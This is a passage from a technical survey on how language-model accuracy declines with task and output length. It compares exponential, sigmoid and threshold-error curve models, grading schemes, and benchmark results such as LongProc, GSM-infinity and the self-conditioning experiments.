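Here λ(n) is the predicted average length in tokens. The constant ñ, about 118, is the geometric mean of the tested sizes, which ran from 2 to 500. A is the predicted length at n = ñ, and the exponent α sets how fast the length grows. Doubling the list would double the output length if α were 1 and leave it unchanged if α were 0.

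On list lookup, α was between 0.52 and 0.57 for the five models, so doubling the list made correct responses 1.43 to 1.48 times as long. For the largest model, A was about 4,400 tokens and α was 0.52, so the fit predicts about 9,300 tokens for a list of 500 numbers, even though the task is to report only one of them. A varied from about 1,800 to 4,700 tokens between models, with no clear trend by model size. Across all four tasks and three sampling temperatures (settings for how random the model's word choices are), α ranged from 0.41 to 0.89.

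An exponent below 1 means that models wrote fewer tokens per item as the problems grew. This looks odd for addition, because summing n numbers requires using each of them. Laber and colleagues suggest that a model may add several numbers at once without writing down the intermediate totals. Selection could also explain it, because the fit uses only correct responses. If long attempts at large problems fail more often, the correct ones will be shorter than the typical attempt. The fitted curve is therefore a poor guide for setting a token budget. A designer also needs the lengths of failed attempts, with reasoning and answer tokens counted separately.

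### Grading long answers

The grading rule matters more as answers get longer. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) asks models to fill in fields, typically only four or five, from a source. On text sources, the highest share of correct values was 83.0%, but the highest share of completely correct responses was 52.6%. On images, the two figures were 67.2% and 13.0%.

Giving credit for each item requires deciding what counts as an item. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) illustrates this with matrix multiplication. If a grader compares characters or tokens, a wrong entry such as −130 can earn partial credit because some of its digits match those of the correct entry, so the grader should compare whole entries instead.

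Scoring also requires a rule for matching items in the response to items in the reference. Suppose the correct answer to a list-reversal problem is 8, 3, 6, 1, 4, 9, 2, 7. Three faulty responses would score as follows.

| Response | Whole answer | Same position | Best alignment | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, **5**, 1, 4, 9, 2, 7 (one wrong digit) | fail | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | item 3 |
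| 8, 3, 1, 4, 9, 2, 7 (one digit missing) | fail | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 | item 3 |
| 8, 3, 6, 1, 4 (stops early) | fail | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | item 6 |

Comparing items by position penalizes a single omission as if the model had got most of the list wrong. Alignment fixes this by matching the returned list to the required list as well as possible before counting. Zhang and colleagues align their long record lists, where order does not matter, and then report precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, and recall is the share of required values returned correctly. Under their scoring rules, a gap between the two can only come from missing or extra records, so lists that stop early are easy to spot.

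Per-item credit works less well for chains. If a model makes a mistake only at step 10 of the running example, and no multiplier is zero, all the later values will usually be wrong too, and the model will score nine out of 100. The grader can instead recompute each step from the model's own previous value, which would give one wrong step and 99 correct ones.

The position of the first error is useful for both kinds of task because it shows how far the model got before making a mistake. But a perfect response gives only a lower bound, since the model might have failed at the next item or a thousand items later. The measure also requires answers in a fixed order, and it does not distinguish a copying slip from a reasoning mistake. The position of the first error in a 300-item answer may not predict accuracy on 50-item problems, because a model may work differently when asked for a shorter answer.

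Whole-answer accuracy is still the natural main score, since it matches the definition of task accuracy and avoids disputes about partial credit. The other measures need no extra data if the designer stores the full responses, and they help explain why the main score fell.

### Benchmarks with long structured answers

*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has six tasks in which the model follows a given procedure and writes out the result in a fixed format. Its three levels have answers of up to about 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. In one task, every city on a list has exactly one outgoing connection, and the model writes each leg of the route from one city to another. Grading varies by task. The route must match exactly, tables extracted from web pages receive credit by row, and a program checks only the final solution to number puzzles.

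Scores fell for all 23 models as answers got longer. GPT-4o averaged 94.8 at the shortest level, 83.4 at the middle one and 38.1 at the longest. The models are older, mostly from 2024. The averages do not isolate output size, because one task is missing from the shortest level and another from the longest, and because the prompts also get longer. In the route task, prompts grow from about 1,200 tokens to 12,000, while GPT-4o's accuracy drops from 98% to 34%.

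The number puzzles offer a cleaner comparison because their prompts stay at about 5,600 tokens while the required output grows from about 500 to 6,500. The decline was less regular on these puzzles. Llama-3.3-70B solved 77% at the shortest level, 89% at the middle one and 61% at the longest. With 100 puzzles per level, chance could easily produce a rise almost as large as the initial one.

Business documents make the answer format harder to follow. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six models 35 real PDF documents and asked for their contents as JSON, a strict text format for structured data. Their benchmark, *ExtractBench*, is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. The results for three of the five document types show the pattern.

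| Document type | Average pages | Distinct fields | Answer tokens | Valid responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 900 | 67% |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 25,000 | 39% |
| Company financial filings | 60 | 369 | 24,000 | 0% |

A response counts as valid if a program can read it and it has the required structure, even if its values are wrong. Of the three groups of documents, the longest had the highest rate of valid responses. All the failures in that group came from the two Claude models, which could not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that output volume, rather than input length, is the main predictor of failure.

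That conclusion fits the first two rows of the table but not the third. Research papers and financial filings required about the same number of tokens, yet no model produced a valid response for any filing. The filings have 369 different fields, whereas the research papers reach a similar length by repeating a few fields for every cited work. With only five document types, the study cannot separate the effect of the amount of output from the effect of its variety. A synthetic generator could separate them by holding the answer at 300 values and changing only the number of different fields.

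Long answers may also get harder towards the end. Ye and colleagues tested this by dividing the correct output into quarters. Before scoring each quarter, they gave the model the correct text of all the earlier ones, so that its earlier mistakes could not affect the result. Accuracy was still lower in the later quarters, both on the route task and on a task that involved tracking what a story character believes.

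## What curve accumulating errors would produce

In the simplest model of accumulating errors, every step has the same probability of success, whatever happened earlier. This leaves out the decline Ye and colleagues found towards the end of long answers, but the model predicts an exact curve, so departures from it are informative.

### Independent steps with constant accuracy

Suppose that a model carries out each step of the running example correctly with probability p. Two steps in a row both succeed with probability p × p, and a chain of k steps succeeds with probability

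task accuracy = p^k

The horizon length H is the chain length at which task accuracy falls to a chosen level s. Solving p^H = s gives the formula that Sinha, Arun and colleagues derived in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025):

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it is 693 steps.

| Step accuracy | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 50% horizon |
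|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,932 |

When the step error rate ε is small, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69/ε, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. This is because (1 − ε)^N is almost equal to e^(−εN) and never exceeds it, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. A model whose step accuracy improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point on a one-step test but can handle chains ten times as long.

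Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to AI agents, measuring task length by the time a person would need instead of the number of steps. If the risk of failure is constant for each minute of that time, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one task would have a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

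The same formula can include output size. If the model writes each of the answer's m items correctly with probability w, task accuracy is p^k × w^m. With p = 0.999, w = 0.9995 and a chain of 300 steps, accuracy is 74% when the answer is one number and 64% when it is the results of all 300 steps. If the model must always report the whole chain, m equals k and the formula becomes (p × w)^k, which depends on p and w only through their product.

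### When the assumptions fail

Sinha and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that step accuracy is constant, that steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never corrects a mistake. They offer it as an illustration, and their experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy. Models that answered without extended reasoning made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

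If accuracy falls with each step, the curve starts higher and then drops faster than it would with constant accuracy. The table compares a constant error rate of 1% with one that starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each further step.

| Step error rate | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| Rising from 0.5% | 69% | 37% | 5% |

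The rising error rate gives a curve very close to e^(−ak − bk²), where a and b are constants. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula and several others in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They preferred e^(−βkα^(k−1)), where β is the error rate in a one-step problem and each added step multiplies the error rate of every step by α. If α is 1, this is the ordinary exponential. Even if α is 1.02, the error rate per step is about seven times as high in a 100-step problem as in a one-step problem.

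One of these formulas describes a chain whose later steps are harder than its earlier ones, and the other describes a longer problem that is harder from its first step. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether longer problems are harder from the start by giving two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest single cause. Accuracy at the end of the task would not have revealed this, because both kinds of failure can produce the same curve.

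Errors that are not independent can raise task accuracy as well as lower it. Take 100 problems with ten steps each and an average step accuracy of 90%. If errors are independent, the model solves about 35 problems. If it fails every step of ten problems and no step of the others, it solves 90. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of calls to software services, reports a similar gap. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 94.9% of segments when it attempted each one alone. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap may come from the grading, which checks only the last segment and the earlier results that later ones depend on.

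The curve stays exponential under self-correction as long as the model corrects the same share of its mistakes at every length. If it corrects half of them, an error rate of 1% becomes an effective rate of 0.5%, and the 50% horizon doubles to about 138 steps. A model that runs short of tokens may check less of its work on long problems, which would steepen its curve.

### Guessing floors and sigmoids

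Under p^k, accuracy goes to zero. On many tasks, however, a model that has lost track can still be right by luck. Laber and colleagues therefore fitted an exponential decay towards a floor:

p(n) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the problem size, p0 is the accuracy at a hypothetical size of zero, and p∞ is the floor that accuracy approaches as problems grow. Each time the size increases by the decay scale ν, the distance to the floor shrinks to 37% of its earlier value. With p0 = 1 and p∞ = 0, the formula equals p^k, and a step accuracy of 0.99 corresponds to a ν of about 99.5. A p0 below 1 allows for failures unrelated to size, such as when the model misreads the instructions in a fixed share of cases.

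Their parity task shows how a floor arises. The model receives a string of n zeros and ones and must say whether the number of ones is even or odd. Suppose it reads the digits one by one, keeps track of the answer so far, and makes an error in 1% of steps. A second error cancels the first, so accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^n, or 57% at 100 digits, where p^k would give 37%. Accuracy never falls below 50%, so there is no 50% horizon, and the designer has to choose a higher level. This model's 75% horizon would be about 34 digits. The version of the running example that wraps its values into the range from −9 to 9 has 19 possible answers, so its floor is only about 5%.

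Laber and colleagues fitted the formula with a common floor for all five models, and again with a separate floor for each. Blind guessing would give every model the same floor, so if the floors clearly differ, some models probably have a better way of guessing than others.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near 100% at first, drops around a midpoint and then levels off near zero. Plotted against length, its usual formula is

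accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^((k − k0)/w))

where k0 is the midpoint and w sets the width of the drop. This is the curve to expect if every attempt has a breaking point, a length beyond which it fails, and the breaking points cluster around k0.

A different formula gives an S-shape when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of length:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + (k/h)^β)

Here h is the midpoint and β is the steepness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this curve to estimate how long a task an agent can complete, with human working time in place of k. Its tail is much longer than the other sigmoid's because, on a logarithmic axis, going from 100 steps to 200 is as large a change as going from 200 to 400.

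### Errors that cross a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli derive their curve from an account of what goes wrong inside the model. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight in the calculation of the next one. Each step in their tasks requires only a few of those tokens, but the model also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. Their formula rests on four assumptions:

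- The model works like an ideal one whose attention settings are slightly off.
- It produces a wrong token when its internal error exceeds a fixed threshold.
- The largest error in a response follows a bell curve in each of q directions, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong tokens.
- The typical size of that error grows as c^α, where c is the length of the problem.

The exponent α depends on whether the small errors are correlated. Unrelated errors partly cancel, like steps in random directions, so their total grows with the square root of the length and α is 1/2. If the model instead makes the same small error whenever it meets the same digit, the errors all push in one direction. Their total then grows in proportion to the length, and α is 1. Raju and Netrapalli set α to 1, which gives

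accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

The noise level r is the size of the errors relative to the threshold. Γ is the gamma function and γ is the incomplete gamma function. Their ratio is the probability that the largest error stays below the threshold.

With q = 2, we can picture the error as a dart thrown at a flat board, where the answer is correct if the dart lands inside a circle around the centre. The darts scatter more widely as the problem gets longer. At short lengths, nearly all of them land well inside the circle, so accuracy stays close to 100%. Accuracy drops quickly once the scatter is about as wide as the circle.

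For q = 2 the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table uses r = 0.0001 and compares the result with an exponential and two sigmoids, all chosen to give the same accuracy at length 100.

| Curve | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| Incomplete gamma, q = 2 | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% |
| Sigmoid in length, w = 20 | 95% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| Sigmoid in log length, β = 1 | 77% | 63% | 46% | 30% |

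A benchmark that tests only length 100 can't distinguish these curves, although their predictions for length 200 range from 1% to 46%. Measured curves also vary in shape. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), the exponential fitted best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but Hou and colleagues rejected it for all 19 of their curves.

In the incomplete-gamma row, accuracy at long lengths falls to roughly a quarter each time the length doubles. In general, the tail shrinks as c^(−αq), which is c^(−2) here. The main text of Raju and Netrapalli's paper gives the tail as c^(−2αq), but the expansion in their appendix leads to c^(−αq), which matches the numbers in the table. The exponent can be understood by returning to the darts. When their scatter is far wider than the circle, the chance of a hit is about the circle's area divided by the scatter's area, which grows as c². With q directions,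 area becomes q-dimensional volume, and the scatter's volume grows as c^q when α is 1.

The number of directions also determines how abrupt the drop is. In the running example, the fitted q was about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the fitted values, the formula gives Flash nearly 100% at 50 steps, 59% at 100 and 5% at 150, and gives Pro 99%, 81% and 62% at the same lengths. Accumulating errors can therefore produce an abrupt drop for one model and a gradual decline for another on the same task, without any sudden change in how either model works.

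The data hardly constrain α, so a good fit does not establish the mechanism. Averaged over all models and tasks, α = 1/2 fitted as well as α = 1, and the best value was 0.74. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which they can interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. The choice matters for extrapolation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the running example, q is about 1.0 with α = 1 and about 3.7 with α = 1/2, and both fits are good. At very long lengths, doubling the chain would halve accuracy under the α = 1 fit and cut it to about 28% of its value under the α = 1/2 fit.

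### Cliffs made by the axis

The formula p^k can also produce a large apparent cliff when accuracy is plotted against puzzle size. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right with probability 0.99, independently of the other moves. Its accuracy on the shortest solution for n disks is then 0.99^(2^n − 1). The table also shows checker jumping at the same accuracy per move.

| n | Tower of Hanoi moves | Accuracy | Checker jumping moves | Accuracy |
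|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 35 | 70% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 48 | 62% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 63 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 80 | 45% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 120 | 30% |

Accuracy falls from 73% at five disks to 8% at eight, and at ten the model almost never succeeds, even though its accuracy on each move stays at 99%. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it squares the overall accuracy and multiplies the result by 0.99. Squaring reduces accuracy by a larger proportion the lower it already is, which produces the apparent collapse.

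Widely spaced test lengths have a similar effect. A model with 99% accuracy per step would complete chains of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps correctly 90%, 37% and 0.004% of the time. Plotted at evenly spaced ticks, these scores resemble a sigmoid, and a reader could mistake the last drop for a limit of the model.

### Cliffs made by the score

All-or-nothing grading can make gradual change look sudden in a similar way. This idea became prominent in a debate about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. The horizontal axis there is model size instead of problem length, but the same p^k arithmetic applies.

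Suppose the probability p of getting each digit right rises steadily from one model to the next. If an answer has L digits and all must be correct, accuracy is roughly p^L.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer, 5 digits | Whole answer, 20 digits | Expected wrong digits out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 0.1 |

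For the 20-digit answers, the two weaker models seem to lack the ability completely and the strongest seems to have acquired it, but the number of wrong digits falls with each stronger model. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they rescored the answers of four models from the GPT-3 family to multiplication and addition problems. Accuracy jumped with model size, while token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, improved gradually. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, exact matching and a right-or-wrong grade for multiple-choice questions.

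Schaeffer and colleagues also point to small test sets. If a model's true accuracy is 0.1%, it will score 0% on a 100-problem test about nine times out of ten. When they generated more problems, even the small models scored above chance. A difficulty curve has the same problem at its hardest settings, where low accuracy and complete inability look alike.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens do not succeed independently, and say only that the approximation matches the observed pattern qualitatively. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) also objects that edit distance may not measure arithmetic skill. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit needs correcting, but the answer is wrong by 7,000. Berti and colleagues also criticize some of the plots for showing accuracy on a logarithmic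 scale, on which a rise from 10% to 100% can look gentle. The objection to edit distance is weaker for list reversal, where each item is a separate piece of work and an error is equally serious in any position.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied with experiments in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They followed three models through training and tested them on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to about 2.2. They report the same threshold with two graded measures based on the probability the model gave each option. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong scoring does not explain every jump. It is less relevant to long answers, because each exam question requires only one choice, so errors cannot accumulate.

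A sharp drop in whole-answer accuracy on a difficulty curve can occur even when the error rate per item stays the same. The drop therefore isn't evidence that the model has become much worse at carrying out a step, though it still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right.

### Averages that hide steps

Average accuracy can decline smoothly even when the model fails abruptly on each chain, so it is also a mistake to infer from a smooth curve that every problem gets gradually harder. Suppose a generator draws long chains and cuts each one off at different lengths, and the model always solves a given chain up to some length and never beyond it. If these limits are spread evenly between 1 and 200 steps, average accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to zero.

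Something similar happens in training. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100 training runs in which the average loss fell along a smooth curve. The loss on an individual token in its context typically stayed flat, dropped quickly, then flattened again. The average was smooth because these drops happened at different times for different tokens. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment that trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes. Near the critical size, individual models tended to either learn the task or fail, while the share that learned it rose smoothly with size.

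Averaging across problems can also change the shape of curves that were smooth to begin with. Suppose each problem has a constant error rate per step, but the rate differs between problems. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about 1% per step, average accuracy is 1/(1 + k/100) at k steps, which is the sigmoid in log length with β = 1. It gives 50% at 100 steps, 33% at 200 and 20% at 400. A single error rate that gave 50% at 100 steps would give 25% at 200 and 6% at 400. The average declines more slowly because the model already fails most problems with high error rates at shorter lengths, so its successes at long lengths come mostly from problems with low error rates. The error rate per step then seems to fall as chains get longer, even though it is constant within each problem.

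Zhao proves that any curve of this family with β of 1 or less could have come from such a mixture. In a dispute about Ord's half-life, Ord concluded after later analyses of agents' success rates that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao replies that the curve alone cannot support this conclusion, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve.

Running the model several times on the same problem helps separate the explanations. Suppose average accuracy at 100 steps is 50%, the runs are independent, and the model attempts every problem twice.

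| What lies behind the 50% | Share of problems solved both times |
|---|---|
| The model always solves half of the problems and never the others | 50% |
| Error rates vary between problems, as in the mixture above | 33% |
| Every problem has a 50% chance of success | 25% |

The 33% is the mixture's accuracy at 200 steps. Two successful runs of 100 steps need 200 correct steps at the same error rate, so they are as likely as one successful run of 200. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's tasks in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

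## What measured difficulty curves look like

Most published difficulty curves fall steadily, apart from chance variation between neighbouring points, but their shapes differ. Some flatten, jump around or turn back up, and several of these have a plausible explanation. Researchers have usually fitted a formula to all their data instead of predicting accuracy at untested lengths.

### Repetitive tasks at many lengths

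Raju and Netrapalli collected about 200,000 responses from three reasoning models on eight tasks. Three of the tasks are list reversal, the running example and the Tower of Hanoi. The other five are:

- choosing numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two of them are neighbours (from 4, 9, 3, 7 the best choice is 9 and 7), with the algorithm spelled out in the prompt
- adding two numbers of equal length
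- adding two such numbers by a prescribed procedure
- adding two binary numbers
- multiplying 7,869 by numbers of increasing length, also by a prescribed procedure

A formula in which errors build up until they cross a threshold failed completely for only one of the 24 combinations of model and task, Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The fitted parameters give the approximate lengths at which accuracy crosses 50%.

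| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum without neighbours | 90 entries | 55 entries | 85 entries |
| Addition | 20 digits | 19 digits | no usable fit |
| Addition, prescribed procedure | 27 digits | 36 digits | 46 digits |
| Binary addition | 12 digits | 16 digits | 15 digits |
| Multiplication | 8 digits | 8 digits | 12 digits |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has a clear lead on list reversal. But by Raju and Netrapalli's own parameters, Flash stays accurate for about as long as Pro on the largest-sum task, and DeepSeek R1 does so on binary addition. This contradicts their statement that Pro's lead recurs in all the other tasks.

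The same model's curve can also be steep on one task and shallow on another, so a designer can't assume that a shape measured on one task will hold on the next. On the largest-sum task, the fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from nearly 100% at 50 entries to about 21% at 100. On the running example, it is still at 81% after 100 steps.

These good fits are only moderately strong evidence of smoothness. Raju and Netrapalli fitted each curve's two free parameters using every tested length, so they did not test the formula's predictions on lengths left out of the fit. They also say that their numerical measure of fit can be used to compare two formulas but not to establish that either is good in absolute terms. Despite the good fits, the formula systematically overestimates Flash's accuracy on short lists in the reversal task.

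### Model size and the rate of decline

Laber and colleagues used smaller models and simpler tasks, including list lookup, parity, adding n whole numbers between 0 and 100, and deciding whether a string of n brackets was properly nested. They generated 100 problems at each of 12 sizes from 2 to 500, then fitted their exponential formula both with a common floor and with separate floors.

To choose between the two versions, they left out one combination of model and problem size at a time, refitted the curves and scored the prediction for the missing point. This is closer to a real test of predictability than fitting all the data at once. The common floor predicted better for addition and list lookup, and separate floors predicted better for brackets and parity. For each task, the table gives the decay scale from the version that predicted better, at the models' recommended temperature. A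 larger decay scale means a slower decline.

| Task | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 67 | 131 | 212 | 363 |
| List lookup | 75 | 202 | 615 | 287 | 679 |
| Brackets | 27 | 42 | 39 | 45 | 34 |
| Parity | 25 | 81 | 57 | 42 | 103 |

Addition is the clearest case. If the floor is near zero, the smallest model's decay scale corresponds to a mistake on about 3.7% of the numbers it adds, and the largest model's to about 0.27%. Across the five models, doubling the parameters multiplied the decay scale by about 1.6.

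The other rows are much less regular. On list lookup, the 14-billion-parameter model has more than twice the decay scale of the 32-billion one. Two of the values in that row exceed 500, the largest size tested, so they depend on extrapolation. The models were built on two families of base model, Qwen and Llama, which may account for some of the irregularity.

On brackets, the decay scale barely changes with model size. Larger models scored better because their accuracy levelled off at a floor near 50%, the score expected from guessing, while smaller models fell towards zero as they often gave no answer. If two models start at 100% and have a decay scale of 30, but one has a floor of 50% and the other a floor of zero, they would score about 52% and 4% on problems of size 100. Their equal decay scales would hide this difference, and the 52% accuracy could be mistaken for evidence that the first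 model was still solving problems.

The bracket task has a flaw that might have raised scores. The generator makes each improperly nested string by deleting one bracket from a proper one, so every improper string has an odd length, and a model could score 100% by checking only that. Laber and colleagues found that most responses mentioned a stack, the usual tool for checking brackets properly. The larger models also scored close to chance on long strings, which is further evidence that they were not using the shortcut successfully.

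The largest model's accuracy declines over the whole tested range, so its curve tests an exponential shape better than the smallest model's does. With a decay scale of 26 and a floor of zero, the smallest model's accuracy on addition would be about 93% at size 2, 68% at 10, 15% at 50 and 2% at 100. Most of that decline is between sizes 10 and 100, and the only size tested between those two was 50. Laber and colleagues did not compare the exponential with a sigmoid or any other shape.

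### Word problems with up to 130 operations

Zhou and colleagues measured 18 models on GSM-∞, whose problems mix different kinds of operation, and describe the decline in accuracy as sigmoid or exponential. For three models of very different strength, o1-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5, they report that a sigmoid fits with an R² above 0.98, meaning that the curve accounts for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. These fits cover only the medium subset, without filler and with problems in the forward direction.

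Many different functions can fit a difficulty curve with a high R², because most of the variation comes from the overall fall in accuracy from near 100% to near zero. The published results for the hard subset allow a sharper check. If accuracy falls exponentially from 100%, it should reach 10% at about 3.3 times as many operations as it takes to reach 50%.

| Model | First below 50% | Expected 10% point if exponential | First below 10% |
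|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70 | 233 | 110 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 86 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 80 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 60 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 20 | 17 |
| Jamba-1.5-Large | 6 | 20 | 26 |

After falling to 50%, the accuracy of the four stronger models in this table declined much faster than an exponential, as a sigmoid would. The two weakest models were close to exponential. Many of the crossing points are round numbers, which suggests that the tests were widely spaced, so the ratios are approximate. Even so, o3-mini's crossing points would have to be far off for its curve to be exponential. DeepSeek-R1 fell below 50% at 100 operations and was still above 10% at 130, a range too short to determine the shape of its curve.

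Repeated attempts give evidence about the tail of the curve. Zhou and colleagues let two models try each problem several times and measured the area under the curve, which adds up accuracy over operation counts until accuracy drops below 5%. The area grew by a similar amount each time the number of attempts was multiplied by a fixed factor. An exponential tail would produce this pattern if attempts are independent and one correct attempt is enough. With a step accuracy of 99%, the 50% horizon would be 69 steps for one attempt, 122 for two, 183 for four and 248 for eight, and the gain from each doubling approaches 69 steps. If accuracy instead shrank by a fixed proportion each time the length doubled, the gains would keep growing. A sigmoid in length also has an exponential tail, so the result fits both shapes that Zhou and colleagues propose.

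Adding filler changed the curves and the ranking of models. Without filler, the average area under the curve was 3,606 for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,842 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When filler brought the prompts to about 8,000 tokens, the areas were 935 and 1,182. A difficulty curve over operation counts therefore applies only at the prompt length used to measure it.

### Step accuracy that falls during the task

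A model can fail a long problem because it can't work out what to do, or because it makes a mistake while doing it. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that leaves only the second possibility. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and it doesn't have to plan because the words it receives determine which values to add.

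The researchers scored each step against the model's own previous total, so an early mistake did not lower the measured step accuracy of later turns.

In a test of Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, run without extended reasoning, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have a 50% horizon of 69 steps, but the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 steps. Step accuracy dropped as the conversation went on. Horizon length still rose with model size, even among models that were equally good at the first step.

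In separate tests, the models looked up single words and added pairs of numbers with near-perfect accuracy over many turns. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Measuring each operation alone would therefore have overestimated step accuracy on the combined task.

#### The altered-history experiment

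Accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because the model's mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. They set the share of wrong answers in this history, kept the number of turns the same, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which is the direct evidence for self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too did worse when it contained mistakes. Greater size had largely removed the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

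Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the way models learn to continue a text. A model picks up the pattern of worked examples in a prompt, which usually helps. A history full of wrong totals is also a pattern, so the most likely continuation may be another wrong total.

By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched on stayed about the same at turn 100 whatever the share of wrong answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, these models were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Second, the experiment removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked on each turn more or less afresh. The reasoning the researchers inspected did not refer to earlier answers.

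Gemma3 models still made more errors when their history contained mistakes, even when that history included step-by-step working as well as answers. Asking models to check the previous total had mixed results, partly because the checks used many tokens and partly because models made mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt worked better, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. This would fail on a task where a late step depends on an early result.

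Altering answers from earlier turns didn't affect the reasoning models in the experiment, but this doesn't establish that their step accuracy stays constant through a single 300-step response. A wrong intermediate value in the model's current chain of thought is harder to ignore than a wrong answer from an earlier turn, because the next step has to use it.

Weaker evidence suggests that the effect also matters outside synthetic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld were similar to self-conditioning. These figures do not isolate the cause, because an agent can also repeat a mistake when it never learned that it had made one.

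#### Many steps in one response

Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked for a single total. They looked for the largest number of words each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. No model managed more than six without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, some leading models of 2025 scored as follows.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
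| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

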